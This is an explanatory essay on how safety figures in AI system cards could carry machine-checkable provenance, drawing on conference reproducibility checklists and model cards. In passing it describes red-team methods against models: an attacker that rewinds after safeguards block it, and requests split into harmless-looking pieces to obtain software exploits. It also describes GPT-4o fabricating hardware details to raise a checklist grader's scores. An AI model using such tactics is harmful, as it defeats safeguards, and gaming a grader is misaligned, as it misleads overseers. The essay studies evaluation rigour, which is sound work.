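# Machine-checkable provenance for safety numbers in AI model cards and system cards

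## What a published safety number claims and what checking it involves

AI developers publish the results of their safety tests in model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer, and also covers the safeguards around the model, the safety tests and the developer's reasons for release. Both contain safety numbers, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and readers mostly have to take these on trust. A published number's provenance is the documented chain linking it to the computation and data that produced it. Provenance is machine-checkable when a program can test those links.

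A typical safety number appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two names for the same language model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model's "appropriate response rate on the API without a system prompt was 60%", compared with 54% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The rate rose to 94% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, with the default system prompt. Outside developers use the API to send requests to the model, and a system prompt is a standing set of instructions that an operator places before the conversation.

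The sentence makes several claims. One is that a particular model took a particular test and met some standard 60% of the time. The comparison also suggests that the new model did better than the old one, but this claim is weak. The table behind the sentence gives a margin of 14 percentage points either way for each model, and Anthropic itself calls their overall performance comparable. The claim that the system prompt makes a large difference is much stronger, because margins of that size could not account for a rise of 34 points.

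### From the sentence back to the snapshot

Under Anthropic's definition, a conversation counts towards the appropriate response rate only if every one of the model's replies was acceptable. In the section that reports the new model's 60%, Anthropic does not give the number of conversations. If the margin marks a 95% confidence interval, 60% plus or minus 14 points is consistent with about 50 conversations, as are the figures for Mythos 5 (54%) and for claude.ai (94%, plus or minus 7). With 50 conversations, the new model would have passed 30 and Mythos 5 would have passed 27. Anthropic gives counts for some neighbouring tests, including sixteen scenarios of ten conversations each for influence operations, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a policy.

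The 60% must come from a list of conversations, each with a grade. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric specific to its risk area, and for that reason warns against comparing scores across areas. The section doesn't include the rubric or the list of grades, and it doesn't identify the grader, which could be a person, a program or another language model. (For a test of political even-handedness in the same card, Anthropic names a Claude model as the grader.) For the method, Anthropic refers the reader to its card for Claude Opus 5, and in that card to the one for Claude Sonnet 5. Each time, Anthropic describes the method as "largely similar" to the one before, which doesn't specify what changed.

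The raw outputs, meaning the model's full replies before grading, would settle much of this. Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and report that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, and sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help, in replies that otherwise discouraged self-harm. Without the transcripts and grades, an outsider cannot tell whether such a conversation passed or failed. If five of 50 conversations depended on that decision, it would change the published rate by ten points. A different model, Claude Opus 4.6, also writes the user's side of each transcript, following a persona, objectives and tactics specified by the policy experts. A change of simulator could therefore shift the score even if the tested model stayed the same.

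The run environment is everything in place during the test: the model version, settings, system prompt, safeguards, code, tools and hardware. Anthropic measured the 60% through the API with no system prompt, with the model's "thinking" on, and with the additional safeguards it applies in production switched off. It measured the 94% on claude.ai with the same weights. The wording of the system prompt therefore matters a good deal, but it is uncertain which version Anthropic used. The sentence refers to the default prompt, while the introduction to the section refers to a near-final one. Anthropic also revised the prompt before launch to correct the weaknesses its experts had found in this area, and does not make clear whether the 94% came before or after the revision.

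Environments also keep changing after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that kept the model's name but cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model, by about 85%.

The chain ends at the snapshot, one fixed version of the model's weights. Anthropic ran the tests on the "final snapshot", but that phrase doesn't identify a specific file. A hash would, because it is a short string computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. Model names are a poor substitute for a hash. The card attributes the 60% to Mythos 5.1 in the sentence and to Fable 5.1 in the table. Anthropic explains that the two names are largely interchangeable in this part of the card, so a human reader can match them, but a program that matched the sentence to the table by name would report an error.

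Even a snapshot does not determine behaviour by itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several variants of an OpenAI model, which shared the same underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. With the system-level classifiers disabled, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test of screening evasion. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards also refused every request. A tester could honestly have reported a refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" on this test of close to zero or exactly 100%, depending on the variant used.

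### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as structured descriptions of a trained model, covering its version, intended uses, evaluation data, metrics and known limits. Meta used the name "system card" in 2022 for explanations of how several models work together in a product, and OpenAI used it in 2023 for its account of the risks of GPT-4 and the measures against them. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) distinguishes model cards, which describe a model, from system cards, which describe an assembled system, and evaluation reports, which record one test and the evidence from it. One document often serves all three purposes. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its sentence about the 60% in effect summarizes an evaluation report that the reader does not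 have.

Risk reports now accompany the cards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic draws on that report to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from an earlier rating of very low. Test results can thus serve as premises in a longer argument about whether a model is safe to release. The documents may also change. OpenAI publishes its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as a set of web pages with a change log, so anyone citing a number from it needs to record the date.

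### Four properties that are easy to confuse

If Anthropic wanted to let outsiders check the 60%, it could offer any of several things. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) distinguishes four of them. Its argument is about research papers but applies to system cards with little change.

*Reproducibility* means that someone else can rerun the experiment. To rerun the one behind the 60% figure, an outsider would need the persona specifications, access to Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, the rubric, the grader and the snapshot. Of these, the card gives only the simulator's name.

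*Replicability* concerns whether the rerun gives the same result. Language models rarely repeat themselves exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. If the 14-point margin is a 95% interval, two runs of this test could differ by about 20 points (14 multiplied by the square root of 2) by chance alone. A rerun that came out at 45% would not show that Anthropic had made an error.

Keita and Homan use *provenance* to refer to where the data and code came from. For a safety number, it has to cover every step to the published figure, including the outputs, the grades and the arithmetic. A figure's provenance can still be checked when the test can't be reproduced. If Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.6, nobody could rerun the same test, but anyone with a full record could still trace how 30 passes (if it was 30) became 60%. Conversely, an outsider who reran the test and got 61% would learn something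 about the model but very little about where the published figure came from.

In computer security, *nonrepudiation* means that a party cannot later deny having sent or received a message. Keita and Homan use the term for a record that ties a reported result to a computation that really took place, and that the author cannot later alter or deny. Anthropic's cards show why this is a separate matter. On the same suicide and self-harm test, Claude Fable 5 scores 96% on claude.ai in the Opus 5 card and 100% in the later Fable 5.1 card. The shift was larger in a test of malicious requests to a coding agent, where Claude Opus 5's refusal rate was 89.00% in its own card and 83.6% in the Fable 5.1 card, although Anthropic describes the test in the same terms both times.

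Anthropic attributes differences of this kind to "evaluation updates", and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But an outsider cannot tell whether the company reran the test, changed the grader or recalculated old results. If each figure had a sealed record, usually secured by signatures and independent witnesses, both numbers would remain available and a reader could see what had changed between them.

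### Present, consistent, true

Each safety number could come with an evidence record, a structured file that holds or points to everything needed to check the number. A program could test that file at three levels of strictness.

The weakest test checks whether the record includes required fields such as the number of conversations, the grader and the snapshot. The 60% figure would fail because it lacks a conversation count. This test is worth running because omissions are common and easy to find, but it is also easy to pass, since somebody could just type "final snapshot" into the snapshot field.

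A stronger test is whether the fields agree with one another. The program recomputes the rate from the grades, then compares the sentence with the table and the table with the record. Sometimes the published text is enough to reveal a mismatch. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes 61 malicious prompts with ten runs each, which makes 610 runs, and reports a refusal rate of 89.00%. No whole number of refusals out of 610 gives that figure, since 542 would be 88.85% and 543 would be 89.02%. There is probably an ordinary explanation, such as failed runs being left out of the count or the rate being an average over several settings. But either the denominator or the metric definition (the rule that turns grades into a number) differs from what the description implies, and a few lines of code would have caught this before publication.

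Software alone cannot tell whether the fields are true. A developer could invent 50 transcripts, mark 30 of them as appropriate and fill in every field in the correct format. The program would recompute 60% and report no error. Human readers can't reliably spot invented results either. Keita and Homan print two tables of plausible results for a sentiment classifier and ask the reader to pick the real one, then reveal that they made up both.

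The check still requires a witness, which is a person, organisation or device that observed the run and that the developer does not control. Software can then confirm that the record matches what the witness signed. Someone still has to trust the witness, but that takes less trust than accepting every number a developer publishes.

The outside testers who already appear in system cards mostly run their own tests rather than check the developer's numbers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research, using five tasks it chose and ten business days of API access. It drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement and says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It can vouch for its own findings, but not for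 the refusal rates that Anthropic measured in-house and printed in the same document.

A number can also have perfect provenance and still measure the wrong thing. Keita and Homan concede that verifying the numbers from a badly controlled experiment does not make it a good experiment. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives an example from biology. Even a sound measurement of a model's ability to spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that the model can help a user rescue a failed experiment.

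Anthropic applies this reasoning to one of its own results. In the Fable 5.1 card, it reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range for Anthropic's upper tier of harmful manipulation on a test in which the model runs a simulated influence campaign. But it classes the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. The 60% figure has the same limitation, because Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in distress. Even a complete and truthful record of those conversations would not establish how the model treats a real user in distress.

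## What reproducibility checklists at machine learning conferences achieved

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteer reviewers help decide which papers are accepted. Since 2019, several of these conferences have required authors to complete a checklist about the evidence behind their results. An author who ticks a box only declares that the evidence exists, while an evidence record would contain much more. But thousands of authors have completed these checklists, and several groups have studied how carefully and truthfully they did so.

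### How the forms work

The machine learning conference NeurIPS adopted its first reproducibility checklist in 2019, together with a policy on sharing code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes all three. Authors marked each of the checklist's 17 items yes, no or not applicable at submission and again before publication. Several items would suit a safety number unchanged, such as the exact number of evaluation runs, an explanation of any excluded data and a clear definition of the statistic.

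A broader paper checklist followed in 2021. NeurIPS (2021) took some of its wording from the earlier list and also drew on other kinds of documentation, including model cards. The current version, in the NeurIPS (2026) author template, has 16 questions on subjects from error bars to safeguards against misuse. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and justify each answer in a sentence or two. If they answer yes, they should point to the section where the material is. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final ones with the paper.

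NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist. Answering "no" to a question on it is typically not grounds for rejection, as NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers in its *Main Track Handbook*. NeurIPS calls a "no" "perfectly acceptable" if the author gives a proper reason, though it warns that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to a few questions, including whether readers could reproduce the main experiments. This leniency makes sense, because authors who expected a "no" to get their paper rejected would have a strong reason to write "yes". But it means that NeurIPS requires authors to complete the checklist while doing little to ensure that their answers are true. Reviewers don't have to open the supplementary files, where the code would be. NeurIPS can revoke a paper over a breach of its code of ethics, but only if somebody notices the breach.

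The N/A option would be a problem for an automatic check because, under the 2026 instructions, it can mean either that a question is not applicable or that the information is not available. A theorist who ran no experiments and an experimenter who lost the logs could therefore give the same answer.

ICML, another large machine learning conference, relies more on encouragement. The author instructions in ICML (2026) do not include a reproducibility checklist. ICML encourages authors to submit code, and it considers the reproducibility of results and the availability of code when deciding on papers. Authors may submit code through an anonymous GitHub repository, but only on a branch that they will not modify after the deadline. This rule bears directly on provenance because it keeps reviewers and authors looking at the same version.

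Natural language processing (NLP) conferences started using their own checklist in 2020. One version, NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), covers computing infrastructure, running time and the number of parameters in each model. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for many NLP conferences, now uses a longer checklist that also covers ethics and social impact.

Keita and Homan describe REFORMS, a 32-item reporting list for any science that uses machine learning, which 19 researchers from computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on. It goes further than the conference lists on matters such as data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training, but like them it depends on authors reporting honestly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead awards badges to papers after volunteers have examined their code and data. This is a stronger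 test because someone other than the author runs the code, but authors can decline it without penalty, and at most venues it takes place after acceptance.

### Did authors report more?

Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, around the time of the first checklist. Little of this increase can be credited to the checklist, because NeurIPS also changed its code policy that year, from allowing code to expecting it. ICML reached 67% in 2019 with a policy of strongly encouraging code, so habits in the field may have been changing anyway.

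Under the 2019 policy, NeurIPS also accepted a reimplementation by the authors in place of the code that had originally produced the results, which limits what the 74.4% means for provenance. This is reasonable if the aim is to let other researchers build on a method, but a reimplementation doesn't let anyone trace the published number to its source.

NeurIPS asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper, and 34% said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, which Pineau and colleagues consider encouraging. This is only a correlation, and reviewers who like a paper may rate its checklist more favourably. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

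The NLP conferences produced more data. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists of 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. To estimate what had changed, they compared the answers for accepted papers with what earlier researchers had found by reading 50 papers from 2018. Eight of the ten items covered by both datasets were reported more often, including computing costs, performance on validation data, summary statistics such as error bars, and hyperparameters (the settings that researchers choose before training).

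This is the best evidence that a checklist improved reporting, and it is fairly weak. The 2018 figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors describing their own work, so some of the increase could be exaggeration, as Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge. They found almost no change after the initial rise. After they excluded a few outliers, probably caused by changes to the form, the largest gap between any two of the four conferences averaged 2.2 percentage points across checklist items.

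Only 46% of submissions claimed to link to their code. Reviewers rated these papers 0.3 points more reproducible on a five-point scale, but accepted them at almost the same rate as papers without code. So authors had little to gain from sharing code, at least at the review stage. Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were accepted more often, but this is also a correlation, and careful authors probably write both better papers and fuller checklists.

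In a 2018 survey, Gundersen and Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and found that none documented every variable needed to reproduce the work. A typical paper documented 20–30% of them. Keita and Homan cite the survey to argue that checklists fail because they rely on voluntary disclosure. But AAAI did not require a checklist until 2021, so the survey can't show whether checklists work. It is better evidence of what authors leave out when nobody asks for it, which is a reason to try a checklist.

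### Were the answers true?

At NeurIPS in 2019, about 40% of authors declared at submission that they had provided code. Pineau and colleagues compared these declarations with the reviews and found that at least one reviewer confirmed the code was there in 71.5% of cases. Reviewers may have overlooked the code in some of the other cases. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that if NLP authors overstated by the same margin, the true share with code in their data was closer to 33% than to 46%.

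Reviewers were not well placed to catch such errors. They noted in 5,298 reviews that the authors had provided code, but had looked at it in only 2,255 of them. The reviewers were unpaid and working to a deadline, so this is probably more attention than one should expect. Still, it suggests that evidence only a human can check will often go unchecked.

About 6% of the NLP submissions had a "yes" for every item, and at each of the four conferences the acceptance rate for these papers was 3 to 10 percentage points below average. A few may have met every item, but Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many authors answered "yes" throughout because it was the quickest way to complete a compulsory form.

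They recommended publishing the checklist answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a large NLP conference, did this for all its accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected these answers, 23 from each of 3,214 papers. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" to be poor or in bad faith, because the author had written very little or nothing. Publication clearly didn't end careless answers, but it's hard to tell whether it helped without a comparable set of unpublished answers.

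Jinnath and Zhao also found contradictions in 6% of the checklists. The form groups detailed questions under general ones, and the answers must be consistent. For example, an author who reports having no human participants can't also report how much they were paid. Software could catch every contradiction of this kind at submission.

Zuo, Delmas and colleagues (2025) made several such errors in the NeurIPS checklist attached to *FormCoach*, their paper on an AI system that comments on people's exercise technique. They answer "yes" on error bars, but their main results table has single percentages without any. Their justification is that "Evaluation metrics are thoroughly explained and results are discussed." They also answer "yes" on complete proofs, although the paper has no theorems. In one answer they promise to release their evaluation code "soon", and in the next they say it is already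 on GitHub. These errors look like haste rather than dishonesty, but a program that checked only whether every field was filled in would have passed the form.

### Running the code

Artifact evaluation should do better, since the volunteers work with the code itself. The main evidence comes from a study by Olszewski and colleagues, summarized by Keita and Homan, of nearly 750 machine learning papers from a decade of four leading computer security conferences. Only 40% of the papers had artifacts, and 44% of the available artifacts ran successfully. About 18% of the papers, or roughly 130, therefore had available, working code.

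All four conferences had introduced committees to evaluate artifacts, but Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in whether artifacts were available or worked. This is a disappointing result for the strictest of the schemes. The study was observational, because no one assigned papers to evaluation at random, and it could have missed a small improvement. But if the committees had greatly changed the field's habits, a sample of this size would probably have shown it.

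Working code does not establish that a paper's numbers came from running it. Keita and Homan point out that an author could submit sound code but report figures from a different, more favourable run, so they want conferences to require signed records of the computation. Systems researchers on a 2023 panel instead wanted artifact evaluators to focus on whether others can reuse the code rather than whether the exact numbers match. Both positions are reasonable, but only a check on the numbers would help someone who has to rely on a published safety result.

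Papers and their code may leave out much of what a reader needs. Pineau and colleagues cite a study by Edward Raff, who attempted to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who knew their results were solid may have been more willing to help, so the gap may overstate the value of their advice. But a difference of that size suggests that many results were sound but badly documented, a problem better records could fix.

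### A language model as the checker

Since reviewers have little time, conferences might have a language model do the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this at NeurIPS 2024. Authors who volunteered could submit a draft before the deadline. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the draft, the author's answer and the justification, and returned comments and a score, which only the draft's authors saw.

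The assistant received 234 submissions. Of the 63 people who completed surveys both before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to revise something, though they had been more enthusiastic beforehand. Among 52 comments about problems, 20 reported inaccuracies, including a case in which the model mistook a thought experiment for a real one. Another 14 said the assistant was too strict, and the scores support this complaint. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, so the scores did little to identify the papers with serious gaps.

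Some authors responded to the feedback by submitting their papers a second time. Of these 40 papers, 39 had at least one rewritten justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. But length is a poor measure of quality, and there was no control group, so Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the assistant improved the papers.

Their most useful result for provenance came from attacking their own tool. They gave another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, the assistant's feedback and told it to rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. After three rounds, average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The assistant gave full marks to rewritten justifications that included a description of hardware found nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address for code.

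A current model would be more likely than GPT-4 to notice that the hardware was missing from the paper. It could also open the link, which the assistant in the trial had no way to do. But a better model wouldn't help catch an author who put the same fabricated detail in both the checklist and the paper. That would still require independent evidence of the run.

### What carries over to safety numbers

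The 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility checklist would have been useful to Anthropic. An employee completing it for the 60% figure on suicide and self-harm would have had to answer "no" to the item on the exact number of evaluation runs. The answer about excluded data might have explained the odd 89.00% refusal rate in the Opus 5 card. Checklists seem best suited to accidental omissions like these.

A similar checklist for system cards would have to cover smaller units than the whole document. NeurIPS authors answer each question once per paper, which is tolerable when the paper has a few main experiments. A long system card can contain hundreds of results from different teams, with different graders and settings, so a reader could learn almost nothing about any particular number from a single "yes" on error bars. The checklist would also need separate answers for information that doesn't apply,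 that the developer is withholding, or that nobody recorded. An author could currently answer N/A in all three cases.

A more serious difference is that conferences can reject papers. Almost any researcher will fill in a form, however carelessly, to avoid desk rejection. A developer publishes its card on its own website, where no reviewer can reject it. Anthropic, for example, could leave the form blank and still publish the card on the day of the release. A purely voluntary checklist for system cards would therefore probably achieve less than the conference checklists did.

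Secrecy is the other obstacle, and conferences have mostly dealt with it by making exceptions. The 2019 code policy let authors withhold confidential data and proprietary software if they explained why. Some of the worry was overstated, since most papers with industry authors reportedly had code by the final deadline. But research code is much easier to release than the weights of a commercial model or the prompts of a biological weapons test. Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors with confidential data add results on a public dataset. A developer could likewise add results on a public safety test, but they would not help anyone check the number from the secret one.

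For closed models, NeurIPS asks that other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results" and lets authors choose the path. A conference can leave this vague because most papers can offer code or data instead. For a safety number that depends on secret weights and prompts, the developer would have to describe the path in detail, because outsiders would have no other way to check the number.

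## What current system cards disclose about their safety numbers

A developer can publish the number of prompts, the grader's identity and the run settings without revealing its weights or test prompts. Current system cards include some of these details and leave out others.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai. In a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows what each company provides alongside its numbers.

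| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | System card | Blog post |
| Metric definition | Yes | Partly: share of requests refused |
| Number of items | No | No |
| Repeats per item | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Yes: ±0.73 points (API), ±0.08 (claude.ai) | No |
| Grader | No | No |
| Grader's error rate | No | No |
| Exact snapshot | Partly: "final snapshot" | Model name only |
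| Sampling settings | Partly: thinking on | No |
| System prompt | Partly: none (API), near-final production version (claude.ai) | No |
| Safeguards in force | Yes: production safeguards off | Implied: the model's own refusals |
| Raw outputs | No, but one paraphrased example | No |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since a blog post is normally less detailed than a card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static and multi-turn jailbreak tests, where most of the missing details would belong. Those sections are short, beginning on page 13, with the next topic starting on page 15. The discussion of whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is far longer, running from page 43 to page 70.

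Readers can't tell from the two percentages which model is safer, because the tests differ. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, while OpenAI tested attacks on one kind of safeguard. The scoring may differ too. Anthropic counts a response as harmless if it "did not facilitate the requested harm", so a model can pass by giving a safe answer. OpenAI reports a refusal rate, and it is unclear how a safe partial answer would score.

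It is also unclear which of OpenAI's safeguards were on during the test. OpenAI describes three layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. The 91.5% figure appears in a passage about the first layer, so it probably describes the model without the classifiers. Anthropic, by contrast, states that it tested without its production safeguards.

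The scores also depend on how OpenAI chose the requests. Its wider tests of harmful requests draw on real use of its products and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If OpenAI built the cyber set in a similar way and kept the attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, that selection would partly explain both Sol's low score of 59% and Astra's improvement over it. OpenAI's sentence about the 91.5% does not rule this out.

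### What the missing count conceals

As with the 60% figure on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's margins of error make it possible to estimate how many responses it graded. If a margin *m* is a 95% interval and the responses are independent, a rate *p* implies a sample of about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

The results below are estimates from this formula.

| Model and setting | Harmless rate | Margin (points) | Implied responses |
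|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0.73 | 3,600 |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.08 | 28,000 |
| Mythos 5, API | 97.09% | 0.20 | 27,000 |
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.21 | 26,000 |
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% | 0.16 | 53,000 |
| Sonnet 5, API | 96.67% | 0.15 | 55,000 |

The older models fall into two groups, which the thinking settings tested may explain. When users can turn a model's thinking on or off, Anthropic tests both settings and pools the results. When thinking is always on, it tests only that setting. Running the same prompts in both settings would give Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 about twice as many responses as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

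The published margin for Fable 5.1 on the API doesn't fit. The model's thinking is always on, so one would expect about 27,000 responses and a margin of about 0.27 points, but the published margin is nearly three times as wide. Anthropic may have used fewer prompts or repeats, calculated the margin differently, or made a typing error. Disclosing the number of responses would show which explanation is right without revealing anything about the prompts.

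Anthropic's main comparison still holds. Fable 5.1's rate is 1.67 points below Opus 5's, more than twice the combined margin of about 0.75 points. Anthropic calls the new model's rate "somewhat below" that of recent Claude models, which fairly describes the percentages. But the share of responses that facilitated harm was more than 80% higher for Fable 5.1 than for Mythos 5, at 5.33% compared with 2.91%.

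Anthropic's table gives only overall rates, which could also hide a much larger change in one area. Anthropic attributes most of the 1.67-point gap with Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances. If the 16 policy areas carry equal weight and this one accounts for more than half of the gap, its harmless rate fell by at least 13 points. The weights may well be unequal, so the fall could be smaller or larger.

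Some of these failures may be a matter of grading, which Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative. In its example, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Many such responses discouraged drug use, but the grader flagged them for procedural detail. Reasonable people could disagree about that rule. Anthropic reports a similar weakness in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later. That model's harmless rate was again slightly below Opus 5's, mainly because of its responses about illegal substances.

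The grader's error rate would help readers judge how many of Fable 5.1's failures on the API were real. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses and missed no harmful ones, false alarms would account for over a third of those failures. The grader flagged only 0.47% of all responses on claude.ai, which suggests that it is more accurate than that. But the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt probably led the model to give plainer refusals, which are easier to grade. The claude.ai result is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the grader judges borderline answers on the API, where errors are most likely.

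Readers need to know the number of trials even when a model makes no mistakes. Anthropic reports, without a margin of error, that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign requests on the API. With no refusals in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which would be 1% for 300 requests and roughly 0.01% for 27,000. In the child safety results, the harmless rate is 99.90% plus or minus 0.15 percentage points, an interval that extends past 100%. This is common when a simple approximation is used near 0% or 100%, and a short note on the method would have prevented any confusion.

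### Where the cards give more detail

Anthropic discloses much more about a cybersecurity test it calls rewind-attacker. A version of Claude without safeguards plays the attacker and can make up to 400 calls to the tested model. It can see when a safeguard blocks it, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An automatic check tests whether the attack reached a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files.

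Anthropic also lists what it changed since its previous report on this test. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, improved the sandbox, upgraded the model that looks for cheating and set the number of runs at eight per model. It then reran the test on three older models. But for the 94.67% result, Anthropic attributes differences from earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates". The longer description shows that Anthropic keeps the relevant information and can publish it without revealing the tasks. However, the results appear as a figure, so software would have to read the values off an image before comparing them with anything.

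The same card usually gives counts for outside tests. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Readers can recalculate the 1% success rate from these counts (2 of 200).

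A count still needs a metric definition. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known software vulnerabilities. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted behaviour. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked harmless. Only four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, always with the help of a weaker model. The number of successful attacks could be 11, ten, four or zero, depending on whether the permitted behaviour counts, whether a break requires a working exploit, and whether Fable 5.1 must produce it alone. Anthropic explains its reasoning well enough for readers to choose among these counts, which they could not do from a success rate alone.

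System cards can also describe tests of dangerous capabilities in specific terms. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict the outcome of biology experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. From this, readers can tell that the test is small and that OpenAI had a good reason to keep the items private, since a model could otherwise have learned the answers in training.

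Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2, released in November, has similar detail about people who used the model in a test of biological and chemical risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new system cards on his blog, quotes some of it. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 did. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have triggered its next risk threshold. This criticism is fair, because a complete record of the test would establish what the participants reported but not how close the model came to the threshold.

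These examples suggest that developers tend to give counts when a test is small, involves people or comes from outside the company. Large automated tests of harmful requests get less explanation, perhaps because they are routine. These tests are the easiest to document, because the software that runs them has to record every prompt and grade anyway.

Developers sometimes publish test items. The appendix to the Fable 5.1 card contains the questions Anthropic asked the model about its welfare, along with a blocklist used for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. Publishing the harmful requests would be riskier, since some could serve as templates for misuse and others could end up in training data. Publishing only the number of requests in each policy area would avoid both risks.

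### PDFs, web pages and change logs

Anthropic publishes each card as one long PDF. OpenAI publishes a web page for each section on its Deployment Safety Hub, alongside a PDF of the whole card. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. But OpenAI's format has an advantage for programs, because an evidence record could link to the page for a single test, whereas a link to Anthropic's card leads to the whole document.

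OpenAI also spreads its results over more documents. In 2026 it published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3 and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7. It then published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26 and the GPT-6.2 card on November 17. The September card has a section on static jailbreak tests that is missing from the October 7 contents list, and both October documents list a mental health benchmark that is missing from the September contents. OpenAI may have good reasons for these changes, such as retiring a test that every model passes. A reader following one number from model to model would need to know whether the test has ended, changed its name or moved to another section.

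Both companies keep change logs, at least for some cards. Anthropic corrected the Claude Opus 4.6 card several times in February 2026. One correction changed the score on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic helpfully recorded both values but didn't explain the change, which could have come from a rounding mistake, a new run or a copying error. Anthropic also hosts a copy of the card at a different address without a change log, so a reader with that link would not learn of the correction.

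Some corrections change the description of a test instead of its score. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level listed for Fable 5's best score on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Anyone who tried to repeat the result in those two days would have used the wrong setting. Anthropic also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on the figures in three sections. A program that compared the labels with a record of the run would have caught both errors.

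OpenAI's corrections can be harder to follow. Six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training. The timing matters because a developer that has a test during training may, deliberately or not, train the model to do well on it. OpenAI also expanded its discussion of limitations, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The log summarizes these changes in prose. Unlike Anthropic's entry for MMMU-Pro, it does not show the old and new text side by side, so readers need a saved copy of the first version to see exactly what changed.

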